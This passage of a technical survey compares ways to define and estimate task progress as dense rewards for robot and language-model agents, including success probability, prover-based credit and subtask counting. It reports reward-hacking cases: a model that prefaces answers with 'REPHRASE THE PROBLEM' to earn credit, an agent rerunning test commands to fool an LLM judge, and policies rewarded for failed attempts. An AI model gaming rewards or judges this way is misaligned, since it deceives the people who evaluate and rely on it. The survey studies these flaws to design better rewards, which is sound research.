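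Many models that output a "success probability" estimate whether the task is already complete, not whether the agent will eventually succeed. Midway along the careful route, with the egg in the gripper, the probability of eventual success is 1, but the probability that the task is complete is 0.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) estimates completion with a general-purpose video-language model and no extra training. The prompt contains the video up to some moment, a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and a question about whether the statement is true. The score is the log probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word. This avoids asking for a percentage, which open models handle badly. On 497 successful recordings, the scores had a value-order correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.32 when the same model had to write percentages for shuffled frames,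 as in GVL.

A perfect completion detector would answer "no" until the last moment, which would make it a sparse reward. TOPReward's score rises gradually only because the model becomes less certain that the task is unfinished as the scene looks more finished. The score therefore measures how much the scene resembles a completed task and does not predict whether the robot will succeed. Two robots, each holding an egg just above a bowl, could score the same even if one is about to crush its egg.

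The score depends on the instruction. For 150 successful recordings, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. Because even the right instruction gives a low probability, the score is better for ranking videos than as a literal probability. Chen and colleagues rescale each recording to peak at about 1 when they plot progress curves, but they compare attempts using the raw probabilities because rescaling makes failed attempts peak at about 1 too. A version that combines several prompts ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer's trained success predictor.

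Failure monitors are closer to a forecast. Liang and colleagues describe SAFE, which uses the internal activations of the robot's own policy and is trained on attempts with known outcomes. In their illustration, SAFE's failure score rises when the robot stalls on the second of two shoes, and triggers an alarm before the attempt has failed. Like any estimate of V^π, such a monitor is specific to one policy, and developers have to refit it for another.

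### Why the average change is zero

An exact success probability already accounts for everything the policy is likely to do next. While π itself is acting, the score therefore has no tendency to rise:

E[V^π(s′)] = V^π(s).

Elapsed fraction, by contrast, rises at every step. The change in success probability splits into two parts:

V^π(s′) − V^π(s) = [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)] + [V^π(s′) − Q^π(s, a)].

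The first bracketed term is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. The rest is luck, meaning how well the action turned out compared with its average outcome. Each part averages zero when π chooses the actions.

For the agent that takes each route half the time, only a few moments in the egg task change the score:

| Event | Score before | Score after | Reward |
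|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the careful route | 0.85 | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| First step of the quick route | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| Quick route: egg lands safely (70%) | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| Quick route: egg breaks (30%) | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 |

The two possible rewards at the end of the quick route depend only on luck and average to zero, since 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.3 × 0.70. The remaining reward comes from the choice of route and is 0.30 higher for the careful route, which equals the difference in success rates.

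Discounting doesn't change this result. With γ = 0.9, the luck at the end counts for less but still averages zero, so the quick route earns −0.15 as before. With the same conversion and discount, the quick route did better under elapsed fraction. Discounting can still matter in a task with several decisions, because it gives more weight to the early ones.

### When an episode stops early

If each step's reward is the change in score, and the developer sets the last score to the true outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the undiscounted rewards add up to that outcome minus the starting estimate. This reward is sound for a task judged only by success, as it would be with any other score that ends in the true outcome. The scores in between cancel, so the reward stays sound even if they are wrong or estimate the chance of success for a policy other than the one being trained.

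The guarantee fails if a time limit stops the attempt and the developer leaves the last estimate in place, as in the earlier example of the robot with the plate. Suppose the estimator predicts how often the demonstrators would succeed from each state, and they succeed 90% of the time when the egg is just above the bowl. A robot that holds the egg there until time runs out keeps a score of 0.9, because it gets credit for what the demonstrators would have done next.

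Refitting the estimator to the robot's own policy eventually corrects this, because a policy that never moves the robot has a success probability of zero. But the correction comes only after the robot has learned to stay still and the developer has collected the failures.

How the developer should score the last state depends on why the attempt stopped. If the time limit is part of the task, an unfinished attempt is a failure and should score 0. The estimator also needs the remaining time as an input, or it will give the same scene the same score with 100 steps left as with one. If the developer stops attempts only to save computing time and the task could have continued, a score of 0 would penalise good work. The developer can reasonably use an estimated probability of success instead, provided the estimate is for the policy being trained.

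### Measuring progress under another policy

Training on the policy's own success probability adds little. Standard policy-gradient training already makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which it estimates from final outcomes. Adding the same advantage as a reward makes the average update larger but doesn't change its direction. The added reward may reduce noise, but it contains no new information about which actions are good.

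Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate policy, which they call the prover. In their work on mathematical reasoning, a language model, the base policy π, writes a solution step by step. The prover μ is a policy that could take over at any point. The credit for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α[Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)],

where the first term comes from the true outcomes of the base policy's solutions and the second is the change in the prover's chance of success. The weight α was 5 for the smaller model they trained this way and 3 for the larger. If the base policy finds the key step and then makes an arithmetic error, the outcome alone would discourage the whole solution. The prover's chance of success rises at the key step, so that step can still earn credit.

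A prover can be too weak or too strong for this. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts and a very strong one succeeds wherever it starts, so its chance of success hardly changes from step to step. For example, a best-of-K prover makes K attempts with the base policy and succeeds if any of them does. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table compares two possible steps, after which the base policy would succeed 5% and 15% of the time.

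| K | Prover's chance after the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

They also prove that, for small updates in an idealised setting, the improvement in the base policy has a lower bound that grows with

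Var[A^μ] + E[A^μ · A^π],

where A is the advantage under each policy, and the variance and average run over the base policy's actions. The variance is large if the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other term is negative if the prover tends to favour steps that hurt the base policy. Neither term requires the prover to be the better problem solver. In reinforcement learning, a model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover both for itself and for a model with 9 billion, even though the policies in training soon overtook it.

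On competition mathematics problems, training with both prover progress and the true outcome raised accuracy by more than 7% over training with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth of the data. Using the scores to guide the search for solutions raised accuracy by more than 8% over writing complete solutions and picking the one that an outcome model rated highest. Earlier automated step rewards had achieved gains of only 1–2%.

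These gains depend on crediting each step with only its own change in the prover's score. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. If Setlur and colleagues had done that, the changes from state s onward would have added up to the final outcome minus V^μ(s). The outcome is already in the reward, and V^μ(s) is the same for every action in that state, so the prover would have had no effect on the average update.

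The prover can guide training only because later changes don't count, but this also means the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose a step raises the base policy's chance of success by 0.1 but lowers the prover's by 0.05, perhaps because it begins a method that the prover handles badly. With α = 5, the step's credit is 0.1 − 5 × 0.05 = −0.15, so training discourages the step even though it helps the base policy.

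Later papers on language models describe the same tension. *RSPO* (2026) observes that dense step rewards can speed up agent training but may conflict with the outcome reward. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, report that simple rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead to worse final policies. Their method instead rewards progress over longer segments, in a form they show to be unbiased.

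Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's probability of success rather than the change in it. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can solve the problem both before and after this step, so the step gets a high score although it achieves nothing. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, the model rephrased the question, wrote the correct formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

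### Labels for agents that cannot go back

Estimating success probabilities takes a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues completed each partial solution 20 times and collected more than 300,000 labels for each base policy, which comes to about six million completions per policy. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 20 completions has a standard error of 0.11, and many steps would each change the probability by less than that. A model trained on many such labels can average out some of this noise.

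Agents that act in the world often can't retry a step from the same state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file. Researchers have found several ways to manage without repeated attempts.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train an estimator for agents that shop on a simulated website, follow instructions in a grid world and craft items in a text game. They distinguish "promise", which is the success probability Q after an action, from "progress", which is the change in Q from the previous action. They argue that a model trained on promise alone sticks too closely to options that already look good. Their estimator still outputs one number, Q, but its training loss has a term for each:

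(error in Q)²/2 + (error in the change in Q)².

The extra term changes how much each mistake matters but not the target, since an estimator that fitted every Q exactly would also get every change right. If the estimator is 0.1 too high on two successive actions, the change between them is correct, so the extra term is zero. If it is 0.1 too high on one and 0.1 too low on the next, the extra term is 0.04, four times what the ordinary term adds for each action. This weighting makes sense for a score that developers use mainly to compare successive steps.

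The change in Q equals the advantage only if each action has a predictable result, as Xi and colleagues assume. If results are random, the change also includes the effect of chance.

To get labels, they run 16 complete attempts at each task. They adjust the estimate at each step using the estimator's own predictions for later steps, and use the true outcome as the target at the end. They compared this with an older method that makes 16 new attempts from every step and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds. The older label describes a best-of-16 prover rather than the policy's own success probability. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the label is 1 about 81% of the time. The older method also required 1.9 times as much generated text on the shopping task and 2.8 times as much in the grid world, and gave slightly worse results on both.

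Xi and colleagues tested the estimator mainly by letting it choose among an agent's possible actions. With eight partial attempts kept at each turn and eight next actions tried for each, a model with 3 billion parameters completed 76.0% of 100 shopping tasks. It completed 54.5% with an estimator trained by giving every step in an attempt the attempt's final reward. In the text game, the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%, while in the grid world the two were almost equal. The average final reward after a step is also an estimate of success probability, so these gains come from estimating the same quantity better. Removing the extra loss term made results worse. (A different framework, in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), is also named AgentPRM. Small models trained with it outperformed GPT-4o on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.)

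Progress can be measured with less computation when agents search for information. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a reward equal to the change, after each search, in the probability that the agent's model assigns to the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) measures a similar change with a frozen reference model, which plays a role close to that of a prover. Both reward the last turn for the answer itself. The measurement needs no extra attempts, but it requires the correct answer during training. It also measures how likely the agent is to be right if it answers now, which can differ from its chance of eventual success. For example, an agent that has just found the name of the right archive may be almost certain to succeed eventually but still be unable to answer.

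Oh and colleagues extract an advantage from training that has already happened. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly limits how far the trained policy, π*, moves from the policy it started from, π_ref. If β is the strength of that limit and training has reached the best possible policy, then

A*(s, a) = β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)].

An action that training made more likely thus has a positive advantage. With β = 0.1, doubling an action's probability corresponds to an advantage of 0.07. The formula holds even when tools and users respond unpredictably. However, it refers to the reward used in the original training, which may not match success at the current task, and it assumes the best policy, which real training stops short of. Oh and colleagues found that the score did better than trained reward models at picking the best of eight attempts and at predicting failures.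 It came close to a method trained specifically to locate the step where an attempt went wrong. They did not train a policy on the score.

For robots, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell whether a state and action came from a successful or a failed attempt. They add a reward at every step equal to

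λ log(w⁺/w⁻),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are how often successful and failed attempts contain that state and action at that step, and λ is a weight. They also cap the logarithm. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm is the log-odds of success after the action minus the log-odds for all the recorded attempts together, so it is a success probability on another scale. With 100 careful and 100 quick attempts at the egg task, 85% succeed overall. The quick route's first step scores −0.89, because only 70% of the attempts that include it succeed. The careful route's first step has the highest score the cap allows.

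This method needs both successes and failures, but it doesn't need repeated attempts from the same state. Tsao and colleagues prove that, if actions have predictable results, the best policy for the combined reward also has the highest success rate. The proof doesn't cover tasks like the egg task, where the same action can succeed or fail.

### Where the score hardly moves

Early in training, success probability can be almost as uninformative as a reward given only at the end. If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a step that doubles its chances raises the score by only 0.001. Using a prover that succeeds more often, or an estimator based on skilled demonstrators, helps. The score is also flat when success is certain. The careful route scores 1.0 at every step after the first, so a robot learns nothing from the score about how to carry the egg.

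As with discounted value, setbacks barely lower the score if the policy usually recovers. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of successfully folding a shirt, and then a slip undoes two minutes of smoothing. If it succeeds 97% of the time after such slips, the score falls by 0.02, which may be too small a drop to distinguish from noise during training.

In other cases, it helps that a success probability need not fall after an apparent setback. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. A score based on how close the screen looks to the goal would fall when the agent opens the login page. An exact success probability would not fall, as long as the policy can return to the page and post.

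Delay alone doesn't lower the probability of eventual success. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt scores as high as one that takes one minute, and it could drop and pick up the shirt repeatedly without lowering its score if it always recovered. With a time limit, however, each delay makes failure more likely. The shopping agent has six turns, so a wrong click followed by the back button uses up a third of them. If finishing early also matters, the developer has to account for it separately, as RECAP does with its penalty for each step.

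## Progress as the fraction of subtasks completed

A count of completed subtasks describes what an agent has achieved so far, regardless of how long it took or which policy acts next. If a robot slips and wrinkles a shirt it had smoothed, the count falls clearly, even if the robot usually recovers and its probability of success changes little.

For K subtasks done in a fixed order, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, write progress as

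p = ((a − 1) + local progress) / K,

where a is the number of the current subtask and local progress runs from 0 to 1 within it. A robot halfway through the third of four subtasks scores (2 + 0.5)/4, or 0.625. In the weighted form, each subtask has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

p = (total weight of the completed subtasks) + wₐ × local progress.

### What the list and the weights reward

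In the egg task, suppose the two subtasks have equal weight and the robot's reward is the change in score, without discounting. The careful route always ends at a score of 1. The quick route ends at 1 in 70% of attempts and at 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.85. The careful route therefore earns 0.15 more on average. This is half the difference that scoring by the exact success probability would give, because a robot that breaks the egg still gets credit for the bowl.

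The lead is 0.3 times the weight of the egg subtask, so it depends on how someone divides the task into subtasks. If that person splits "set the bowl on the table" into grasping, carrying and setting down, the bowl counts for three times as much as the egg instead of the same amount. The weight of the egg subtask then falls to 0.25 and the lead to 0.075, even though the task is the same.

In both versions the careful route still earns the most. But when no policy succeeds every time, one that never finishes can earn more, as with the plate held above the rack. Suppose a robot has to stack four blocks, and adding the last one works 60% of the time but otherwise topples the tower. With equal weights, stopping at three blocks earns 0.75 and trying the fourth earns 0.6 on average, so the robot learns never to finish. With K equal subtasks and a last one whose failure undoes the rest, trying the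 last one earns more than stopping only if it succeeds more than (K − 1)/K of the time. A weight of 0.7 on the last block would make a robot that has stacked three blocks try the fourth, because stopping would then earn only 0.3.

Equal weights are just as arbitrary for on-screen tasks. An agent that opens a shop's app, searches, picks the right item and enters the address has completed four of five subtasks, so it earns 0.8 even though it hasn't bought anything.

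The definition itself doesn't reward speed, but discounting does, as it does elsewhere. Suppose the robot sets down the bowl at step 10 of the careful route and step 3 of the quick one, and earns credit only when it completes a subtask. With γ = 0.9, its discounted credit is 0.26 on the careful route and 0.64 on the quick one.

Some developers add the preference openly. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, gives each attempt the reward

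0.5 × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + 0.5 × (sub-goals needed / steps taken),

where a language model judges which sub-goals the task needed. The second half is meant to discourage detours, but as written it does not depend on success. For a task with four sub-goals, an agent that reaches one and quits after a single step earns 2.13, while a perfect four-step attempt earns 1. Even if the second fraction could not exceed 1, quitting would earn 0.63, more than the 0.60 for a success that took 20 steps. Paying the speed term only for successful attempts would remove the problem.

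### Recipes from successful attempts

Writing lists of subtasks by hand for thousands of app tasks takes a lot of work, so *PROGRM* derives them from the agents' own successful attempts. For each task, it groups similar successful attempts. It calculates the similarity of two attempts by finding the longest sequence of actions they share in the same order and dividing its length by that of the shorter attempt. Attempts with a similarity above 0.6 go into the same group, and the actions common to a group become a "recipe".

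The method then compares every attempt, including failures, with the recipe it completes most fully. An action that matches position κ in a recipe of length L gets the label κ/L, and every other action keeps the label of the last match. Suppose the recipe for bookmarking an article is to search, open the article, open the menu and tap the bookmark. If an agent searches, scrolls down, scrolls up, opens the article and gives up, its actions get the labels 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Under elapsed-fraction labels, the scrolling would have counted as progress. The developers also padded successful attempts with pairs of actions that cancel out, so the estimator was trained on many examples of actions that achieve nothing.

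The estimator was tested by training a language model with 7 billion parameters to use the WikiHow app, with the change in the estimator's score as the reward. Some tasks have built-in checks for intermediate milestones, so labels from recipes could be compared with labels from the checks. The estimator was also compared with an outcome model, which was trained only to judge whether an attempt had succeeded.

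| Reward used in training | Tasks solved, of 150 | Failures that the reward model took for successes |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 84 | – |
| Outcome model | 88 | 33 |
| Progress, labels from recipes | 89 | 11 |
| Progress, labels from built-in checks | 93 | 2 |

The gain in solved tasks is small. The policy trained on recipes solved one more task than the policy trained on the outcome model, and the one trained on the built-in checks solved five more, differences that could easily be due to chance. The last column is more informative because it shows how each reward model scored attempts by the policy trained on it. The outcome model marked 33 failed attempts as successes, so its policy could earn full reward without doing the task. The progress models made this mistake much less often. Policies trained on progress also got stuck repeating useless actions less often, as expected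 when those actions earn no reward.

Recipes were a weaker source of labels than the built-in checks, and some errors were serious. For example, the recipe-based estimator sometimes gave a high score even when the agent had given an article a thumbs-down instead of the requested thumbs-up.

### Stages in robot recordings

Robot developers usually ask people to divide recordings into stages. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for folding T-shirts, where labels based on frame numbers had given the same flattened shirt progress scores anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. SARM gives the end of each stage the same score in every recording and raises the score linearly within a stage.

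Each stage's weight is the average share of time the demonstrators spent on it. In the earlier shirt example, flattening gets a weight of 0.67, the same value that a model trained on elapsed fraction predicted for the flat shirt. SARM removes the conflict between labels but still weights stages by the demonstrators' timing, so in the earlier plug example a robot that never inserts the plug still gets 0.9.

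Consistent labels do seem to help. Chen and colleagues used the scores to weight the actions in 200 hours of demonstrations, giving more weight to actions followed by a larger gain, and then trained policies by imitation. Each policy made 12 attempts from each starting position:

| Training data | Folding from flat | Folding from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 1 | 0 |
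| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND (elapsed time plus reversed clips) | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Keeping only the quick demonstrations helped with folding but not with flattening, where a robot has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to continue. The policies were never trained by trial and error with the scores as reward, so the experiment shows that SARM picks out useful actions but not that its score is a sound reward. SARM also needed ReWiND's reversed clips, without which it scored failed robot attempts too high.

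*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SARM, returns to time as the prediction target and uses stages only as an input that helps the model locate its place in the task. The model is trained to predict −(T − t)/T, which is the elapsed fraction of time minus 1. The paper reports that this target was easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length. The stages are now general ones, such as "pour", so new tasks need no stage annotations of their own.

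*Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents R²VLM, a model that gives every step equal weight. It processes a few seconds of video at a time and updates a written list of completed and remaining steps after each clip. In some training examples, the instruction matches only the first few steps of the video, and the progress label stops rising where the two diverge. These examples teach the model not to count activity on the wrong task as progress.

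They also compared it with time labels. A simulated household agent was trained to predict its own progress alongside its actions. In familiar rooms, it completed 2.4% of tasks without progress labels, 2.1% with time labels and 3.4% with R²VLM's estimates. This is weak evidence for the definition because nearly every attempt failed in all three cases, and the first two figures come from an earlier paper by another group.

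A second experiment used the change in R²VLM's score as a reward. The share of tasks completed rose from 42% to 50%, while a reward of 1 for each finished step left it at 42%. On the longest tasks, which had five steps, the agent finished slightly more steps on average (3.38, up from 3.31) but completed no more tasks.

None of these labels accounts for real mistakes. SARM's developers discarded recordings with mistakes, and R²VLM's label cannot fall because it is based on the largest number of steps completed so far. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a dataset, ReSTEP, and an estimator, REMORA. ReSTEP contains 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages and the frames in which something went wrong, such as a dropped bottle. Stage weights again come from how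 long demonstrators took on average, measured here only in recordings without mistakes. If a parcel is already in the right place, the robot starts with credit for that stage.

During a marked error, the label falls as fast as it had been rising, then climbs to the usual score by the end of the stage. If progress stood at 0.30 and had been rising by 0.002 per frame, a 50-frame error lowers it to 0.20. The size of the drop depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it undoes. A bottle that falls in five frames lowers the label by only 0.01, even if the robot has to start again. Every recording also ends in success, so the data contain no errors that can't be undone, such as a broken egg.

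REMORA predicts a probability for each of 201 possible scores and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, to avoid jumping between two plausible stages. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this gave an average error of 0.033, against 0.060 when taking the median. SARM, trained on the same falling labels, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the frames slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.978, against 0.959), so most of the benefit may come from the labels.

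### Two identical picks

Counting subtasks requires memory. Suppose a robot has to move two identical cups from a cupboard to a shelf that its camera cannot see. When its gripper closes on the first cup, progress is about 0.25, and when it closes on the second, about 0.75. If the two images look alike, a model that sees only the current image has to give both the same score. Whatever score v it chooses,

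|v − 0.25| + |v − 0.75| ≥ 0.5,

so its average error on the two images is at least 0.25. In general, the error is at least half the difference in progress, and neither more data nor a larger model can reduce it.

ProgressCompass derives a bound for a whole task by summing these unavoidable errors, each weighted by how often such images occur. It distinguishes between facts no longer visible in the image, such as which mat a block came from, the position in a fixed sequence, and the number of repetitions completed.

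Seeing a few earlier frames may not be enough. A model that receives 8 frames chosen at random from 1,000 misses a 30-frame event 78% of the time. Even models that read the whole history misjudged progress. On 120 recordings chosen because they require memory, five existing estimators had average errors between 15.6 and 31.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. When a robot pressed the same button eight times, one estimator gave nearly the same score throughout, so a reward based on changes in the score would have been close to zero after the first press.

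Zhang and colleagues then told each model which subtask was under way and where it began and ended, and the errors fell by 77–82%. Part of this gain is automatic, because knowing the subtask determines most of the score. When each model had to start a subtask from its own previous estimate instead of the correct one, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%.

Their system, ProgressCompass, works out the current subtask without human help. One general-purpose model describes the next subtask and what the scene should look like afterwards. Robometer scores progress within that subtask, and another model checks whether it is complete before the system moves on. If the plan has the right steps, the average error is at most

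(η + λ)/K,

where λ is the average error within a subtask when the system is on the right one. The other term, η, is the average penalty for being on the wrong subtask, counted as the number of steps off plus one. With ten subtasks, a system that is one step off in 5% of frames and has λ = 0.2 has an error of at most 0.03. A wrong plan costs far more, since the bound then allows the largest possible error.

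In the tests, ProgressCompass reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3. When the checking model had no description of the expected result, it often failed to confirm finished subtasks, and the error rose to 17.5.

### Credit that stays after the work is undone

ProgressCompass never reopens a subtask it has confirmed. This keeps the score steady on recordings of successful work, but it could cause problems in training, where a policy can learn what happens after it undoes a subtask. The table shows three ways to reward the egg task, with equal weights and no discounting.

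| Attempt | Pay for every completion | Pay once per subtask | Pay the change in the current count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes both subtasks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sets the bowl down ten times and ignores the egg | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finishes both, then takes the bowl off the table | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Rewarding every completion repeats the mistake that made the bicycle ride in circles, because the robot gets the most reward by lifting the bowl and setting it down until time runs out. Rewarding each subtask only once stops the loop but, like the record-height reward in *Fiatlux*, does not penalize undoing finished work. An agent that bookmarks an article and taps again, removing the bookmark, keeps full credit. Rewarding the change in the number of subtasks currently complete prevents both problems. With discounting, undoing and redoing a finished subtask slightly lowers the total reward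 each time, because the loss comes first and is discounted less than the gain.

This third rule requires checking every subtask again after each action. ProCredit's acceptance checks do this for apps, but a robot's camera may no longer see the bowl, so the robot can't use it to recheck subtasks involving the bowl.

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao et al., 2026) uses a version of the once-only rule for screen agents. A step counts as a milestone only if it establishes a relevant fact that earlier milestones had not. Another part of the reward depends on whether task-relevant items, such as a file or a name, are visible on screen, so a step that isn't a milestone can still receive some reward for keeping them in view.

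An agent can also satisfy a badly chosen subtask by repeating an action, without undoing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of this in training where a language model judges whether an agent has met a list of requirements. If one requirement is to fix and retry repeatedly, the agent can mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command several times. The developers added automatic checks that penalise repeated and empty commands. These checks can only subtract reward, so the agent cannot gain reward by gaming them.

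### How the demonstrators' habits return

In published systems that define progress as the fraction of subtasks completed, much of the score still comes from recordings, even though this definition seems the least tied to demonstrators, since the bowl is either on the table or not. SARM and REMORA take their subtask weights from the demonstrators' timing. R²VLM does not, but its score still rises with time within each step, so a demonstrator's pause before lowering a full cup counts as progress, though with K steps it can add at most 1/K to the score.

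The list can also include steps that are habitual rather than necessary. One of ReSTEP's four parcel stages is returning the arms to their starting pose, so a robot that handles the parcel perfectly but doesn't return its arms loses part of the score. SARM discarded any recording that lacked the full sequence of stages, which also removes any demonstration that completed the task without one of them.

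A fixed subtask order can penalise a robot for following an equally good one. Suppose the list for setting a table has the fork first and the knife second, and each takes 10 steps. The ProgressCompass formula treats the first incomplete subtask as the current one, so a robot that starts with the knife earns nothing until the fork is also down. Without discounting, the robot earns a total of 1 in either order. With γ = 0.9, it earns 0.26 in the listed order and 0.14 in the reverse order.

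Shortcuts raise a harder problem. Hao and colleagues note that an agent may reach the same screen through search, a share menu or its history, and a list based on one route will undervalue the others. In the four-step recipe for bookmarking an article, an agent that finds the article already open needs only the last two steps. If the score is the share of the recipe completed, the agent gets 0.5 even though it succeeded. *PROGRM* labels an action by its position in the recipe, so the same success gets 1. But an agent that opens the wrong article and taps the same bookmark button may also match the last position and get 1. Whether a skipped step was unnecessary depends on the task, and successful recordings show only that people or agents usually took it.

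*PROGRM* keeps several recipes per task, which covers the routes that some agent has already found. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) updates its milestones during training as the agent discovers new strategies. A new route still has to succeed before it can be added to the recipes or milestones, so the reward does little to help the agent find it.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu et al., 2026) instead builds the list of subtasks from the attempt itself. A language model reads the instruction and the agent's own explanations, divides the attempt into groups of actions that share a purpose, and judges both the actions and each group's contribution to the task. On a set of desktop actions that people had marked as good or bad, this method was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the same model with a standard prompt. The method accepts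 unfamiliar routes, but the agent's explanations influence how its work is divided and judged, so a policy trained for long on these scores might learn to write more persuasive explanations.

Writing the list of subtasks from the instruction avoids relying on demonstrators, but instructions leave out most of what people take for granted. If the egg task's two checks are "the bowl is on the table" and "the egg is in the bowl", both pass even when the robot drops the egg and it breaks inside the bowl. The quick route then scores 1 as often as the careful one, unless the list also requires the egg to be whole.

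## Whether trained estimators follow the task or the clock

In a smooth recording, elapsed time and completed work rise together, so an estimator can fit its labels by tracking either one. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found that in demonstrations of two repetitive robot tasks, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions correctly 89% of the time on one task and 80% on the other. The paper is about policies that imitate demonstrators, but progress estimators often learn from the same kind of recording. These recordings contain almost no idle stretches, so training does not penalise a model for relying on time.

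### What value-order correlation can show

Value-order correlation (VOC), the most common test of a progress estimator, cannot detect this shortcut because it only measures how well the estimator's scores correlate with the order of the frames. Ma and colleagues wanted a test that needs only expert videos, without progress labels or policy training. They reasoned that an expert's progress rises throughout a video, so a good estimator's scores should rise too. But a program that outputs t/T without looking at the video also produces rising scores, and its VOC is exactly 1.

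VOC can rank this clock above an exact estimator. If a robot drops an object and recovers, its true progress at ten equally spaced moments might be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. An estimator that outputs exactly these numbers has a VOC of 0.83. Wang and colleagues, who built the ReSTEP dataset of robot mistakes, also warn that VOC can penalise correctly predicted decreases. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) avoids the penalty by computing VOC only on clean successes and testing recoveries separately, but a clock and a good estimator look the same on clean successes.

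### Labels that withdraw credit

In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues present RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark for cases where elapsed time and task progress diverge. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of robot attempting 52 tasks. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures are real. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt.

Annotators split each instruction into conditions, such as which object has to end up where. They then marked when in each video the robot met a condition, failed at it or undid it. A program converted these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot undoes earlier progress. In one attempt to put books back on a shelf, the robot knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds and the score drops to 0. A score that only accumulated completed actions would have ended at 0.25.

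Four sets of videos isolate cases that are rare or unlabelled in ordinary test data:

- **Action without effect:** the robot sweeps a rag across the table, but the stain remains.
- **Broken constraint:** the robot grasps and releases an item cleanly, but into the wrong basket.
- **Lost achievement:** the robot meets a condition and later undoes it.
- **Hidden evidence:** the camera does not show what decides whether the task is complete.

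Liang and colleagues tested 27 estimators. Nineteen are specialised models from 14 methods, seven are general-purpose vision-language models, and one is a model that chooses among fixed answers. They sort reward models into five families by the question the output answers. The families do not match the five progress targets one to one:

| Family | Question | Progress targets it covers | Example |
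|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Success probability | RoboReward |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | Elapsed fraction, fraction of subtasks | ProcVLM |
| Relative | Which state or attempt is better? | The change in any target | Robo-Dopamine |
| Temporal value | What stage is it at, and how much time or return is left? | Steps-to-go, discounted value, success probability under a policy | RynnValue |
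| Hybrid | Several of these at once | A combination | Robometer |

Elapsed fraction and the fraction of subtasks are in the same family because both measure how far along the agent is, although a dropped object affects them very differently. Success probability appears in two families, because a model that forecasts failure belongs to the outcome family, while one that predicts the return under a particular policy belongs to temporal value.

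### Most falls go undetected

To test dense scores, Liang and colleagues compared moments one second apart. Whenever the label changed, they checked whether the estimator's score moved in the same direction. The label changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes (about 10%) were falls. Precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the estimator predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

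F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A control that outputs only elapsed time had a VOC of 1.000, higher than every estimator's, and a falling F1 of zero. RoboReward-4B, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5, came close to this pattern, with a VOC of 0.807 and a falling F1 of 0.072, and it detected only 4.4% of falls. Because its five grades are so coarse, its output stayed the same on 73% of changes. Among the specialised estimators, VOC only weakly predicted how well a model detects falls. In 52 of 153 pairs, the model with the higher VOC had the lower falling F1.

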